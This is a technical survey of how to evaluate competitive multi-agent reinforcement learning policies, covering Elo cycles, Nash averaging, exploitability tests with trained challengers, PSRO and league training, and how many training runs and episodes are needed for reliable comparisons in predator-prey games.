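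| Matches played | Final order | Gaps in rating |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | A, B, C | 382 and 70 points |
| B–C and C–A only | B, C, A | 70 and 70 points |
| C–A and A–B only | C, A, B | 70 and 382 points |

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that for a fixed schedule that connects all the players, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero. Stable ratings are therefore not evidence that the results are transitive. Schedules that match policies with similar ratings are common, but they change as the ratings do, so the ratings may never settle.

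Adding copies of a policy to the pool has a similar effect. Suppose the pool contains five copies of C, perhaps from five runs of a method that always learns the same strategy. B now wins 51.7% of its matches on average and A only 48.3%, so B takes first place even though neither policy has changed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) warns that anyone can raise a policy's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

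These failures also occur with real systems. Balduzzi and colleagues compared three Go programs, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. The AlphaGo version with only a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with only a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried an extended rating that gives each player two extra numbers to describe cycles, and it predicted the right favourite in all three.

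Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, found a cycle among policies for Pokémon battles, with 100 games per pairing. All three policies learned against pools of earlier versions:

- FP drew its opponents evenly from its past versions.
- DO drew them in proportions computed from the results so far.
- BCFP used the same pool as FP but started from a policy that imitated human players.

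FP beat BCFP by 83% to 17%, BCFP beat DO by 83% to 17%, and DO beat FP by 62% to 38%. BCFP had the highest Elo rating of the eleven players, 1768 against 1717 for FP. On the usual scale, those ratings imply that BCFP would win 57% of its games against FP, but it won 17%. The tables became more transitive when the policies had to learn to play with more kinds of Pokémon team, so a cycle found in one version of a game may not persist in another.

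An experimenter can test for the problem before publishing ratings. For each group of three policies, the test adds up the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo can reproduce the results only if this sum is zero for every group. In the invented example it is 2.20 + 0.41 + 0.41, or about 3.0. Measured results almost never add up to exactly zero, so the sum matters only if it is further from zero than chance would produce.

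### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a replacement. It treats the table as a game in which two players each choose a mixture of policies, and finds a mixture that no policy beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each policy's rating is its average result against that mixture.

Balduzzi and colleagues work with log-odds, but percentage points above or below 50% make the arithmetic simpler. In the example, A is 40 points up on B, B is 10 up on C, and C is 10 up on A. The mixture that nobody beats has weights of 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C:

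- A: 40 × 1/6 − 10 × 2/3 = 0
- B: −40 × 1/6 + 10 × 2/3 = 0
- C: 10 × 1/6 − 10 × 1/6 = 0

All three policies get a rating of zero, so none is better than the rest. Using log-odds gives weights of about 13%, 13% and 73%, and the policies still tie. A, the leader by Elo, has little weight in either mixture. If the pool contains five copies of C, they share C's weight of 2/3 and the ratings stay the same.

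Nash averaging also works when the two sides have different roles, because one player can choose among predators and the other among prey. In the 2017 chase with the slightly faster prey, the solution is MADDPG on both sides, because MADDPG predators do better against either prey and MADDPG prey does better against those predators. With the much faster prey, MADDPG prey does better against either kind of predator, and DDPG predators do better against MADDPG prey. Nash averaging therefore rates DDPG predators above MADDPG predators, by 0.298 touches to 0.202, while a plain average over both prey makes them almost level, at 0.310 and 0.304.

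Small changes in the results can greatly affect the method's output. Suppose A still beats B in 90% of matches and B still beats C in 60%, but the share of matches C wins against A varies.

| C beats A in | Weights of A, B and C | Ratings of A, B and C, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of matches | 17%, 17%, 67% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 51% of matches | 20%, 2%, 78% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 49% of matches | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −40, −1 |

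Between the last two rows, C's weight falls from 78% to zero and B drops from a tie to a distant last place. A hundred matches are too few to distinguish a 49% win rate from a 51% one, so a researcher could publish either ranking from the same policies. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump like this. A weaker property does change smoothly, in that a mixture no policy beats in one table can be beaten only slightly in a similar one.

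The tie at zero may also hide useful differences. A beats B by a wide margin and loses to C only narrowly, so someone who expects to meet varied opponents might reasonably prefer A. Nash averaging instead assumes the toughest possible mixture of opponents, which Balduzzi and colleagues call a "harsh master". *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports counter-intuitive effects of Nash averaging in its own tests and treats evaluation as an election. In a chase, each prey would supply one ballot ranking the predators by their score against it. Both ballots from the slower 2017 game would put MADDPG predators first, and the ballots from the faster game would be split.

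Nash averaging is defined only for two-player zero-sum games, as *Deviation Ratings* notes. Simple Tag qualifies if the score is contact frames and the predators count as one player, but games with three separate sides do not. *Deviation Ratings* proposes a method for such games in which copies of a policy also have no influence on the ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists Elo, voting and Nash averaging as current ways to rank agents, so a paper has to name the one it used.

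Nash averaging is a sensible way to choose test opponents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained teams for simulated two-against-two soccer, which had no standard opponents. They played about a million matches between ten teams from different training schemes. Nash averaging gave weight to only three, which they then used as fixed evaluators for new teams. Among these three, team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Because a draw counts for both sides, these rates alone don't prove a cycle, but Liu and colleagues also compared the teams by goal difference and describe their results as non-transitive.

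Those evaluators came from ten teams, so they could not include a strategy that none of the ten had learned. The same limit applies to predator-prey. If every prey in a table hides by the wall, predators that could also catch a running prey get no credit for it, and no rating computed from the table can correct this.

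## Training an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses

A tournament can miss a policy's weaknesses, so researchers also train new opponents to beat it, as Littman did with his frozen soccer policies.

### Exploitability, worked out by hand

The usual measure of such weaknesses is exploitability, or how much players could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, define it for player i as

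εᵢ = Jᵢ(BRᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where Jᵢ is player i's expected return, πᵢ its policy, π₋ᵢ the policies of all the other players and BRᵢ the best response to them. The total exploitability, which many papers call NashConv, is the sum of εᵢ over the players. It is zero only at an equilibrium.

In the earlier example of the trapped prey, the predator earns 10 if it covers the side where the prey breaks out and nothing otherwise. We now assume that the prey loses whatever the predator earns, that the predator covers the left 80% of the time, and that the prey breaks left 60% of the time.

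- The two meet on the left with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and on the right with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the predator averages 5.6.
- The predator's best response to this prey is to cover the left every time. It would then average 6, a gain of 0.4.
- The prey's best response to this predator is to break right every time. It would then concede 2 instead of 5.6, a gain of 3.6.

The total exploitability is 0.4 + 3.6 = 4. In a zero-sum game the actual score cancels out, so the total equals the highest score any predator can get against this prey minus the lowest score to which any prey can hold this predator, or 6 − 2.

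A predator that covers each side half the time averages 5 against every prey, so no prey can exploit it. Against the prey in this example, it scores 5 and the first predator scores 5.6. But the first predator's worst-case score is 2, so a table of scores against this prey would rank the two in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the worst case.

The predator's worst case is 3 points below the 5 it could guarantee with perfect play, and the prey, which can concede 6, is 1 point short of its own guarantee. Dividing the total shortfall between the two sides requires knowing that the game is worth 5. In a symmetrical game the benchmark is obvious, since a perfect player wins half the time. Nobody knows what a perfect predator team would score in Simple Tag, so an experimenter can compare two teams' worst cases but cannot tell how far either is from the best possible.

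### Exact in a card game, estimated in a chase

In a small card game, a program can find the most profitable response to a frozen policy by working backwards from the last bet through the tree of deals and bets. At each decision, it weighs the possible hidden cards by how likely the frozen policy's earlier bets make them, then picks the most profitable action. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that this calculation is intractable in large games because the program has to visit the whole tree.

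Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in some games with movement. In the games in *EMAgnet* (2026), each player steers across a grid until a timer runs out, and its final position decides its move in a small game such as rock-paper-scissors. The players do not affect each other while they steer, so the researchers can convert a steering policy into probabilities of playing rock, paper or scissors and compute exploitability from those. This method fails in a chase, because the players react to each other at every step. Even from one starting position against one prey with a frozen policy, three predators with five actions each have 125²⁵, or about 10⁵², possible sequences of moves over 25 steps.

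Testing a policy against a perfect opponent does not replace training an opponent to find its weaknesses. A program can play Connect 4 perfectly despite the game's roughly 4 × 10¹² positions, but *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) argues that results against that program do not measure exploitability. When every move loses, perfect play only prolongs the game. The paper therefore uses an opponent that chooses at random among losing moves to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions, then switches to perfect play as soon as the learner makes a mistake.

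In most games, researchers use reinforcement learning to train a challenger against the policy being tested. The policy is fixed, so the challenger faces a one-player problem. Its gain cannot exceed that of a true best response, so it gives a lower bound on exploitability. A large gain shows that the policy has a weakness, but a small one may mean only that the challenger learned badly. Timbers and colleagues found that their estimates of exploitability converged to the exact value in small games. In a large game, their method learned to exploit an agent of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program.

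Karthikeyan and Pant's racing experiments show how a weak challenger can make a poor policy look hard to exploit. Measured exploitability seemed to settle for cars trained with two standard methods, TD3 and SAC, yet the TD3 cars often drove in loops without making progress and the SAC cars frequently left the track. Each method also supplied the best responses in its own training, so the challengers probably could not race either and found nothing to gain. *FightLadder* (2024), a fighting-game benchmark, recommends testing every method with the same challenger algorithm and settings.

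### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran the founding experiment on training opponents to find a policy's weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies*. They used the simulated wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers that Bansal and colleagues had released, which had trained by self-play against random old versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. They froze one policy, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The opponent could observe the game but had no access to the victim's network. It received a reward only at the end, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

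In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while a blocker trained to find the runner's weaknesses won 86%. The trained blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner, which could no longer see its opponent, won 99% of games against the new blocker. But the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. The new blocker therefore won by causing the runner to receive observations that made its policy perform badly. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random and one that stayed still each won less than 1% of games.

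Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer reliably beat the ordinary blocker. Retraining against a mixture of both worked better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained more blockers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first new blocker had against the original runner. They did so by lying where the runner would trip over them.

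The effect was much weaker elsewhere. In sumo wrestling a humanoid that falls over loses, so the challenger learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the challengers won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. With four-legged bodies the challengers did poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest this may be because the challenger controls fewer of the victim's observations, since its joints supply 15 numbers in the four-legged body and 24 in the humanoid. The two bodies also differ in how easily they fall, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. The 86% was measured against the only runner available for that game, using the best of five challengers.

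In Simple Tag, a new prey controls 4 of the 16 numbers that each predator observes, and three new predators control 6 of the prey's 14. Tricks that confuse a network are probably rarer when the opponent controls so few inputs. A new opponent may still find a tactical weakness, such as a prey that always dodges to the same side.

### How to run the test

1. **Freeze the policy in the form in which it will play.** If it chooses at random between actions, leave the randomness in. A predator that covers the left 60% of the time becomes completely predictable if the test always takes its likeliest action.

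2. **Train several challengers from different starting points.** Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, train three with different random initial weights, for 100,000 episodes each. At 25 steps per episode that is 7.5 million steps for one role, twelve times as many as in a training run of 25,000 episodes.

3. **Start at least one challenger from a competent policy.** A beginner may never win against a strong opponent, and then it has no reward to learn from. In their Pokémon benchmark, Angliss and colleagues start the challenger from a policy that imitates human players. In a chase, the tested policy's own training partner can serve.

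4. **Count the usual opponent as a candidate.** If no challenger does better, the estimated gain is zero, not a negative number.

5. **Keep the strongest and score it again on new episodes.** Picking the highest of several noisy averages favours the luckiest candidate.

6. **Publish the training budget and the challenger's learning curve.** This curve is meaningful because the opponent is fixed. If it is still rising at the end, the bound is loose. Publish the scores of the other candidates too, because a wide spread suggests that a fourth might have done better.

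7. **Repeat the test for the other role.** Frozen predators need a new prey, and a frozen prey needs new predators. In Liar's Poker, a bidding game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate challenger for every position in the bidding order.

With a predator team, the experimenter must also choose whether to replace one member or all of them. Suppose the old predators only trail behind the prey, and catching it takes three players closing in from different sides. Replacing one predator then improves the team very little, so the prey looks safe, even though three new predators trained together might catch it often.

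Bighashdel and colleagues treat each team as one player, which suits Simple Tag because the predators share a reward. Replacing a single predator tests only whether that predator was doing its part. A whole team is harder to train than a single prey, so the bound on the prey's weakness is probably looser than the bound on the predators'. A paper should state whether it replaced the whole team or one member.

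### When the challenger's gain is not the policy's loss

In the games Gleave and colleagues used, whatever helps the challenger hurts the victim. Under the reward code of Simple Tag and Simple Push, this is not always true, so training a challenger to maximise its own reward there is not the same as training it to find the worst case for the policy under test.

In the table, C is the number of contact frames, B is the prey's edge penalty, and d_A and d_D are the attacker's and defender's distances from the target, each summed over an episode.

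| Policy under test | Challenger | What the challenger's reward adds up to | What would hurt the tested policy most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators in Simple Tag | New prey | −10C − B | The lowest C |
| Prey in Simple Tag | New predators | 10C each | The highest 10C + B |
| Attacker in Simple Push | New defender | d_A − d_D | The highest d_A |
| Defender in Simple Push | New attacker | −d_A | The highest d_D − d_A |

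Of the two hypothetical Simple Push defenders compared earlier, X, which waits at the target, earns more than Y, but Y leaves the attacker with a lower return. A challenger trained to maximize its own reward will learn to play like X, so the researcher will report −7.5 as the attacker's worst case, even though Y would reduce it to −12.5.

A second measure corrects this:

harm = the tested policy's return against its usual opponent − its return against the challenger

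An experimenter should report both the challenger's gain and the harm to the frozen policy, and should train a second set of challengers whose reward is the harm itself. In Simple Push, when the attacker is frozen, the new defender's reward should be d_A alone. When the defender is frozen, the new attacker should be rewarded both for reaching the right landmark and for luring the defender to the wrong one.

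In Simple Tag, the second set is useful against the prey but not against the predators. New predators trained with the reward 10C + B would also learn to drive the prey out of the area and keep it there, which earns nothing under the standard reward. A new prey with no edge penalty would run away from good and bad predators alike, so the test would not distinguish between them. The prey's ordinary reward is the better objective for training a new prey, with contact frames reported beside it.

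Research on adversarial policies has also stopped assuming that the two players' rewards are opposed. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, give the challenger and the victim separate rewards and cite earlier work that redesigned the challenger's reward to make it more effective. They train their own challenger alongside a network that learns to predict the victim's moves. In the same simulated games that Gleave and colleagues used, the challenger won or drew significantly more often than earlier challengers, so the victims were weaker than the earlier results had suggested.

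### Building best responses into training

If challengers keep finding weaknesses, one remedy is to make finding them part of training. Fictitious play does this in its simplest form. In each round k, every player trains a best response to the average of its opponents' past strategies and mixes it into its own average:

πₖ₊₁ = (k/(k+1)) πₖ + (1/(k+1)) BR

Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, replaces the plain average with weights calculated from results. It keeps a growing set of policies for each side and repeats four steps:

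1. Play every policy of one side against every policy of the other and fill in a table of scores.
2. Treat the table as a small game and calculate an equilibrium, which gives each policy a probability.
3. For each side, train a best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the sets.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that both sides start with only rock. The best response is paper, which gets all the weight in the next table's equilibrium. The best response to paper is scissors. The table then contains all three moves, and its equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. No response gains anything against this mixture, so training stops. Self-play against only the latest opponent would cycle through the three moves forever.

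PSRO runs a best-response test in every round, because the gain of each new best response estimates how exploitable the current mixture is. PSRO outputs a mixture of policies, and a player draws one of them at the start of each episode. Any one of those policies may be as easy to beat as a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

League training, which DeepMind developed for the video game StarCraft II, adds agents that specialise in finding weaknesses. Main agents train against the whole league, including old versions. Main exploiters look for weaknesses only in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Leagues often choose opponents based on past results. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that sampling past opponents evenly wastes time on those far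 too weak or too strong to teach anything, while prioritised sampling favours the more challenging ones.

*ApproxED* (2023) takes a more direct approach, training the players to reduce an estimate of exploitability using learned best responses. It beat earlier methods in a range of continuous games, including versions of rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

### Strong players that still lose to a challenger

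*FightLadder* tested these ideas in Street Fighter II, with both players using the same character. The researchers trained agents with several methods, froze the highest-rated policy from each, and trained a challenger against it until the challenger stopped improving. The study is a chapter of Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each cell below gives the figure for the left-side player, then the right-side player.

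| Method | Training steps, millions | Best Elo rating | Challenger's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, trained against the built-in opponent | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league agent's rating is 600 points higher than the independent learner's, which implies that it would win about 97% of their games. It had also trained fourteen times as long. Yet a challenger beat the league agent 94% of the time, compared with 96% for a challenger facing the independent learner, a difference smaller than the spread across the three seeds. On the right side, the league agent was slightly easier to exploit than the independent learner. People could also beat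 the models fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well.

The test may hide real differences between methods for two reasons. First, almost all the win rates are above 90%. The number of steps a challenger needs to win half its games would separate the methods better. Second, the researchers tested single policies, but PSRO aims for low exploitability only in the mixture of policies.

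Angliss and colleagues found the same combination of strength and weakness in Pokémon. They trained a challenger against their top-rated agent in each of four settings, and each challenger won about 100% of its games after 3 million steps. One of the top-rated agents had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong human players also learned to beat that agent after playing it enough times in a row.

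Researchers disagree about whether population methods lower exploitability at all. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that compute exploitability exactly in five large games and carried out more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play and on double oracle, the family that includes PSRO, did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods. This is the strongest evidence on the question because an exact calculation doesn't depend on how strong a trained challenger is, but none of the five games involves a chase. The least exploitable method in *EMAgnet*'s grid games was also a policy-gradient method, stabilized by a running average of its past weights.

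### Tests in tag and keep-away

Few researchers have published tests that train an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses in the particle games. Lowe and colleagues did not run any in 2017. Zhang and Mazumdar trained new predators against a frozen prey, but they used the scores to compare the predators, not to judge the prey.

In the clearest example, Bighashdel and colleagues trained agents with independent DDPG, MADDPG and PSRO on Simple Tag with two predators, Simple Push and physical deception. They then estimated total exploitability with the three-challenger procedure. The agents trained with PSRO were less exploitable than those trained with either older method in all three games, on average over three seeds.

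The result is plausible, but training time may explain part of it. PSRO ran for 50 rounds with 50,000 episodes per side in each, for a total of 5 million episodes, 200 times as many as in the learning curves from 2017. The paper does not give the training length of the DDPG and MADDPG agents. It also does not include the plain policy-gradient methods that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Because the challengers followed their own rewards, the Simple Push figures are weak evidence of how badly an attacker can be blocked.

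The paper mainly proposes a version of PSRO in which both sides learn their best responses from the same recorded episodes, which halves the number of episodes needed. The simplest version did worse than full PSRO because recorded play rarely contains the moves that a best response needs. When half of the recorded moves came from the responses still in training, the results matched full PSRO in the particle games. For finite two-player zero-sum games, the paper proves that taking a share δ of the moves from these responses adds at most 2Rδ to each player's exploitability, where R is the range of possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5 this bound equals R, which exploitability can never exceed, so only the experiments support this setting.

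Karthikeyan and Pant also report exploitability, for a tag game with three predators and for physical deception. Their method, which trains by fictitious play and represents each policy as a diffusion model, had the lowest exploitability. However, predators that are hard to exploit may still catch a weak prey less often than more exploitable ones do. In direct tag matches against a prey trained with SAC, Karthikeyan and Pant's predators won 25 of 100 games, while predators trained with another diffusion-style method won 58.

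Chases on graphs, where players move between connected points, come closest to exact tests. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) uses dynamic programming to compute a strong evader, then plays it against learned pursuers. In one example on a map absent from training, two learned pursuers caught this evader, while two that always took the shortest path got stuck in a loop. Like the perfect Connect 4 program, this evader is not a best response to the particular pursuers it meets. The approach is also hard to extend. *R2PS* (2025) cites a proof that deciding whether a given number of pursuers is enough to catch an evader takes exponential time.

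Researchers have begun to use best responses as training tools in continuous pursuit. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) starts from prescribed pursuers and evaders and trains each new level as an approximate best response to the level below. It also examines whether a best response still works if it takes over partway through an episode, after other policies have shaped the situation. *AgilePE* (2026), which studies a drone chase, compares three training regimes with the same number of samples for each role. Best-response tests also need to train each challenger equally, because a method tested against a longer-trained challenger will look more exploitable than its rivals.

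## How many runs and episodes a comparison needs

Luck accounts for part of every gap between two scores. Players start each episode from different positions, two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different policies, and predators from one run may do unusually well or badly against prey from another. Playing more test episodes mainly reduces the luck of the starting positions, so a comparison can still be uncertain after a very large test.

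### Separating the sources of chance

Suppose predators from run i play prey from run j. Their score in one episode is

X = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + e

Here μ is the average over all possible runs, aᵢ is how far the predators from run i depart from it, and bⱼ is the same for the prey from run j. The term cᵢⱼ is the effect of this particular pairing, and e is the luck of the episode. With R predator runs, S prey runs and E episodes per pairing, the variance of the average score is

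σ_a²/R + σ_b²/S + σ_c²/(RS) + σ_e²/(RSE)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the matching term. Only the last part contains E. A thousand test episodes from one run measure that run's policies precisely but say nothing about what the next run would produce.

In this invented example, all the predators play the same prey. Their scores have a standard deviation of 10 contact frames between episodes and 3 between runs. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true average.

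| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.02 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.58 |

With three runs, playing a hundred times as many episodes hardly improves the comparison. Ten runs with 100 episodes each give a much more reliable comparison than three runs with 10,000 each.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes of variation between runs, from the random initial weights to the order of draws from the replay buffer, and calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argue that fixing the training seeds doesn't solve the problem, because a method may do well with those seeds and badly with others. Testing every policy from the same starting positions doesn't have this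 drawback, because it doesn't hide differences between training runs.

### What three runs can show

If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual interval is

m ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t accounts for s being estimated from a few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. The table gives the resulting intervals in units of the standard deviation between runs. The third column assumes that both methods vary equally between runs, and the fourth gives the smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test can produce.

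| Runs per method | Interval for one method's mean | Interval for the difference between two methods | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 | ± 2.27 | 0.1 |
| 4 | ± 1.59 | ± 1.73 | 0.029 |
| 5 | ± 1.24 | ± 1.46 | 0.008 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | ± 0.94 | 0.00001 |
| 30 | ± 0.37 | ± 0.52 | practically 0 |

A common shortcut is to use 1.96 instead of the t critical value for any number of runs. With three runs, the resulting "95%" interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time.

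The permutation test needs no assumption about how scores are distributed. If the two methods were the same, any three of the six runs could equally well be labelled "new method", which gives 20 possible labellings. The test calculates the difference between the groups for each labelling, and the p-value is the share of differences at least as large, in either direction, as the observed difference. Three runs against three can never reach the customary 0.05, because even if all three new runs beat all three old ones, the real labelling and its reverse both count, and the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

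Agarwal and colleagues advise against relying on such thresholds. With few runs, missing the threshold is not evidence that two methods are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial difference will reach it. They recommend reporting the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

Lowe and colleagues used ten seeds for the tasks with clear success or failure, such as physical deception, and three for the rest, including the chase and keep-away. Extra runs make sense where some runs fail completely, but detecting small differences in a graded score takes many runs too. In the 2017 chase, MADDPG predators made 0.7 more touches than DDPG predators against MADDPG prey. That lead would exceed the interval for three runs only if the standard deviation between runs was below about 0.3 touches. Against DDPG prey the lead was 6.7 touches, and the standard deviation would need to be below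 about 3.

An experimenter needs about six runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two standard deviations, about 17 to detect one standard deviation, and about 64 to detect half of one.

### A worked example with five runs

Zhang and Mazumdar give the mean and standard deviation of the predators' reward over five runs, which is enough to calculate intervals.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
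|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Mazumdar's method | 36.7 | 2.7 | 33.4 to 40.0 |
| MAPPO | 35.5 | 4.9 | 29.4 to 41.6 |
| MADDPG | 30.2 | 9.5 | 18.4 to 42.0 |

A comparison needs an interval for the difference between methods, because two methods can differ even when their separate intervals overlap. The new method's lead over MAPPO is 1.2, with an interval from −4.8 to 7.3, and its lead over MADDPG is 6.5, with an interval from −5.1 to 18.2. Both intervals include zero, so these five runs do not establish that the new method earns more than either.

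The evidence that the new method gives steadier results is stronger. With five runs per method and normally distributed scores, one method's variance has to be about 9.6 times the other's before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference. MADDPG's variance is 12.9 times the new method's, which supports the claim, but MAPPO's is only 3.4 times as large, so the new method may not be steadier than MAPPO.

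### Nine pairings are not nine results

Pairing each of three predator runs with each of three prey runs gives a table of nine cells, as in this invented example of average contact frames.

| Predators | Prey run 1 | Prey run 2 | Prey run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Run 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Run 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

The three cells in a row share the same predators, so if run 1 produced a weak team, all three of its scores are low. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the average each time. Drawing from the nine cells as if they were independent gives a 95% interval of about 8.3 to 11.7, which is too narrow.

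A better method draws whole runs. To compare two methods' predators against the same set of prey:

1. Draw as many of the first method's predator runs as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the second method's predator runs.
3. Draw the prey runs once in the same way, and use that draw for both methods.
4. Look up the matching cells, average them for each method and record the difference.
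5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

Testing both methods against the same sample of prey keeps a prey that is hard for all predators from looking like a difference between the methods. The comparison should leave out cells in which predators face their own training partners and report them separately, since they measure something else.

For the single table above, resampling both rows and columns gives an interval of 7 to 13, which is still too narrow. When a bootstrap draws from three runs, one sample in 27 contains only the weakest run, so the 95% interval stretches from the weakest run to the strongest. If scores vary symmetrically, the true average lies within that range only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for Atari games were also too narrow with three runs, but good from about ten. The ordinary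 t interval for the three row averages is 2.5 to 17.5, which better reflects the uncertainty left by three runs.

The variance formula also applies to opponents. In the tag experiment by Qu and colleagues, 30 runs of each method kept the effect of luck in predator training small, but all the predators faced only two prey. If one of those prey happens to suit one method's style, adding predator runs won't average out that effect.

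### How many runs recent studies use

Thirty runs per method is unusual. Among the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier, Nolfi and Pagliuca's robot chase and Rafieioskouei and colleagues' work on unfamiliar predators each used ten runs. *MAGIC* and Zhang and Mazumdar used five for their predator-prey games. Bighashdel and colleagues used three, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* used one.

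The number of runs can also vary within a paper. Qu and colleagues used ten runs for a warehouse game and one per setting for an experiment with language models, where training took a lot of compute. Their intervals for the language models come from testing the same trained model five times. These intervals are narrow, at most one percentage point either way, because they leave out the variation between training runs.

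Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, attribute the field's low numbers of runs to the computing required. That is a weak justification in the particle games, where thirty runs of 25,000 episodes take about 19 million steps in total, fewer than a single 30-million-step run by Qu and colleagues.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

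One lucky run can dominate an average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 8, 9, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 37 contact frames, the mean is 13, but the interquartile mean is (9 + 9 + 12 + 14)/4 = 11.

Dropping the lowest runs also hides failures. Users will want to know if a method collapses in one run out of eight, so every run's score should appear beside the summary. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs above each score. In the example, 88% of runs score above 5 and 25% score above 14.

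*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports 100 training runs for each of five methods on 26 Atari games, and draws small sets of those runs to see how much published figures could vary. The median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer. The paper computes confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs separately within each task and then combines the tasks. These tools work best on benchmarks with many tasks, and the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, as in most chase experiments.

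An experimenter can turn a chase benchmark into a set of tasks by varying the team size and speed ratio. Six settings with five runs each give 30 runs. Before combining them, the experimenter has to rescale each setting's scores, for example between low and high reference scores from scripted chasers, and should still report each setting separately.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals for most comparisons, but notes that they generally need more data to be narrow and that a t interval can be more powerful when the scores fit its assumptions. For a single chase setting with fewer than ten runs, it is safer to report a t interval alongside all the individual scores.

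If a paper compares two equal methods using eight independent tests at the 5% level, it will report at least one false difference 34% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting for this, for instance by dividing 5% by the number of tests. For eight tests the threshold becomes 0.6%, which a two-sided permutation test cannot reach with five runs per method.

### Protocols and equal tuning

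Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty, and many left out how often they tested or for how many episodes. The papers reported very different scores for QMIX, a popular method, on the same StarCraft benchmark map. Software versions and training lengths explained part of the gap, but the scores still differed after accounting for every detail the papers reported.

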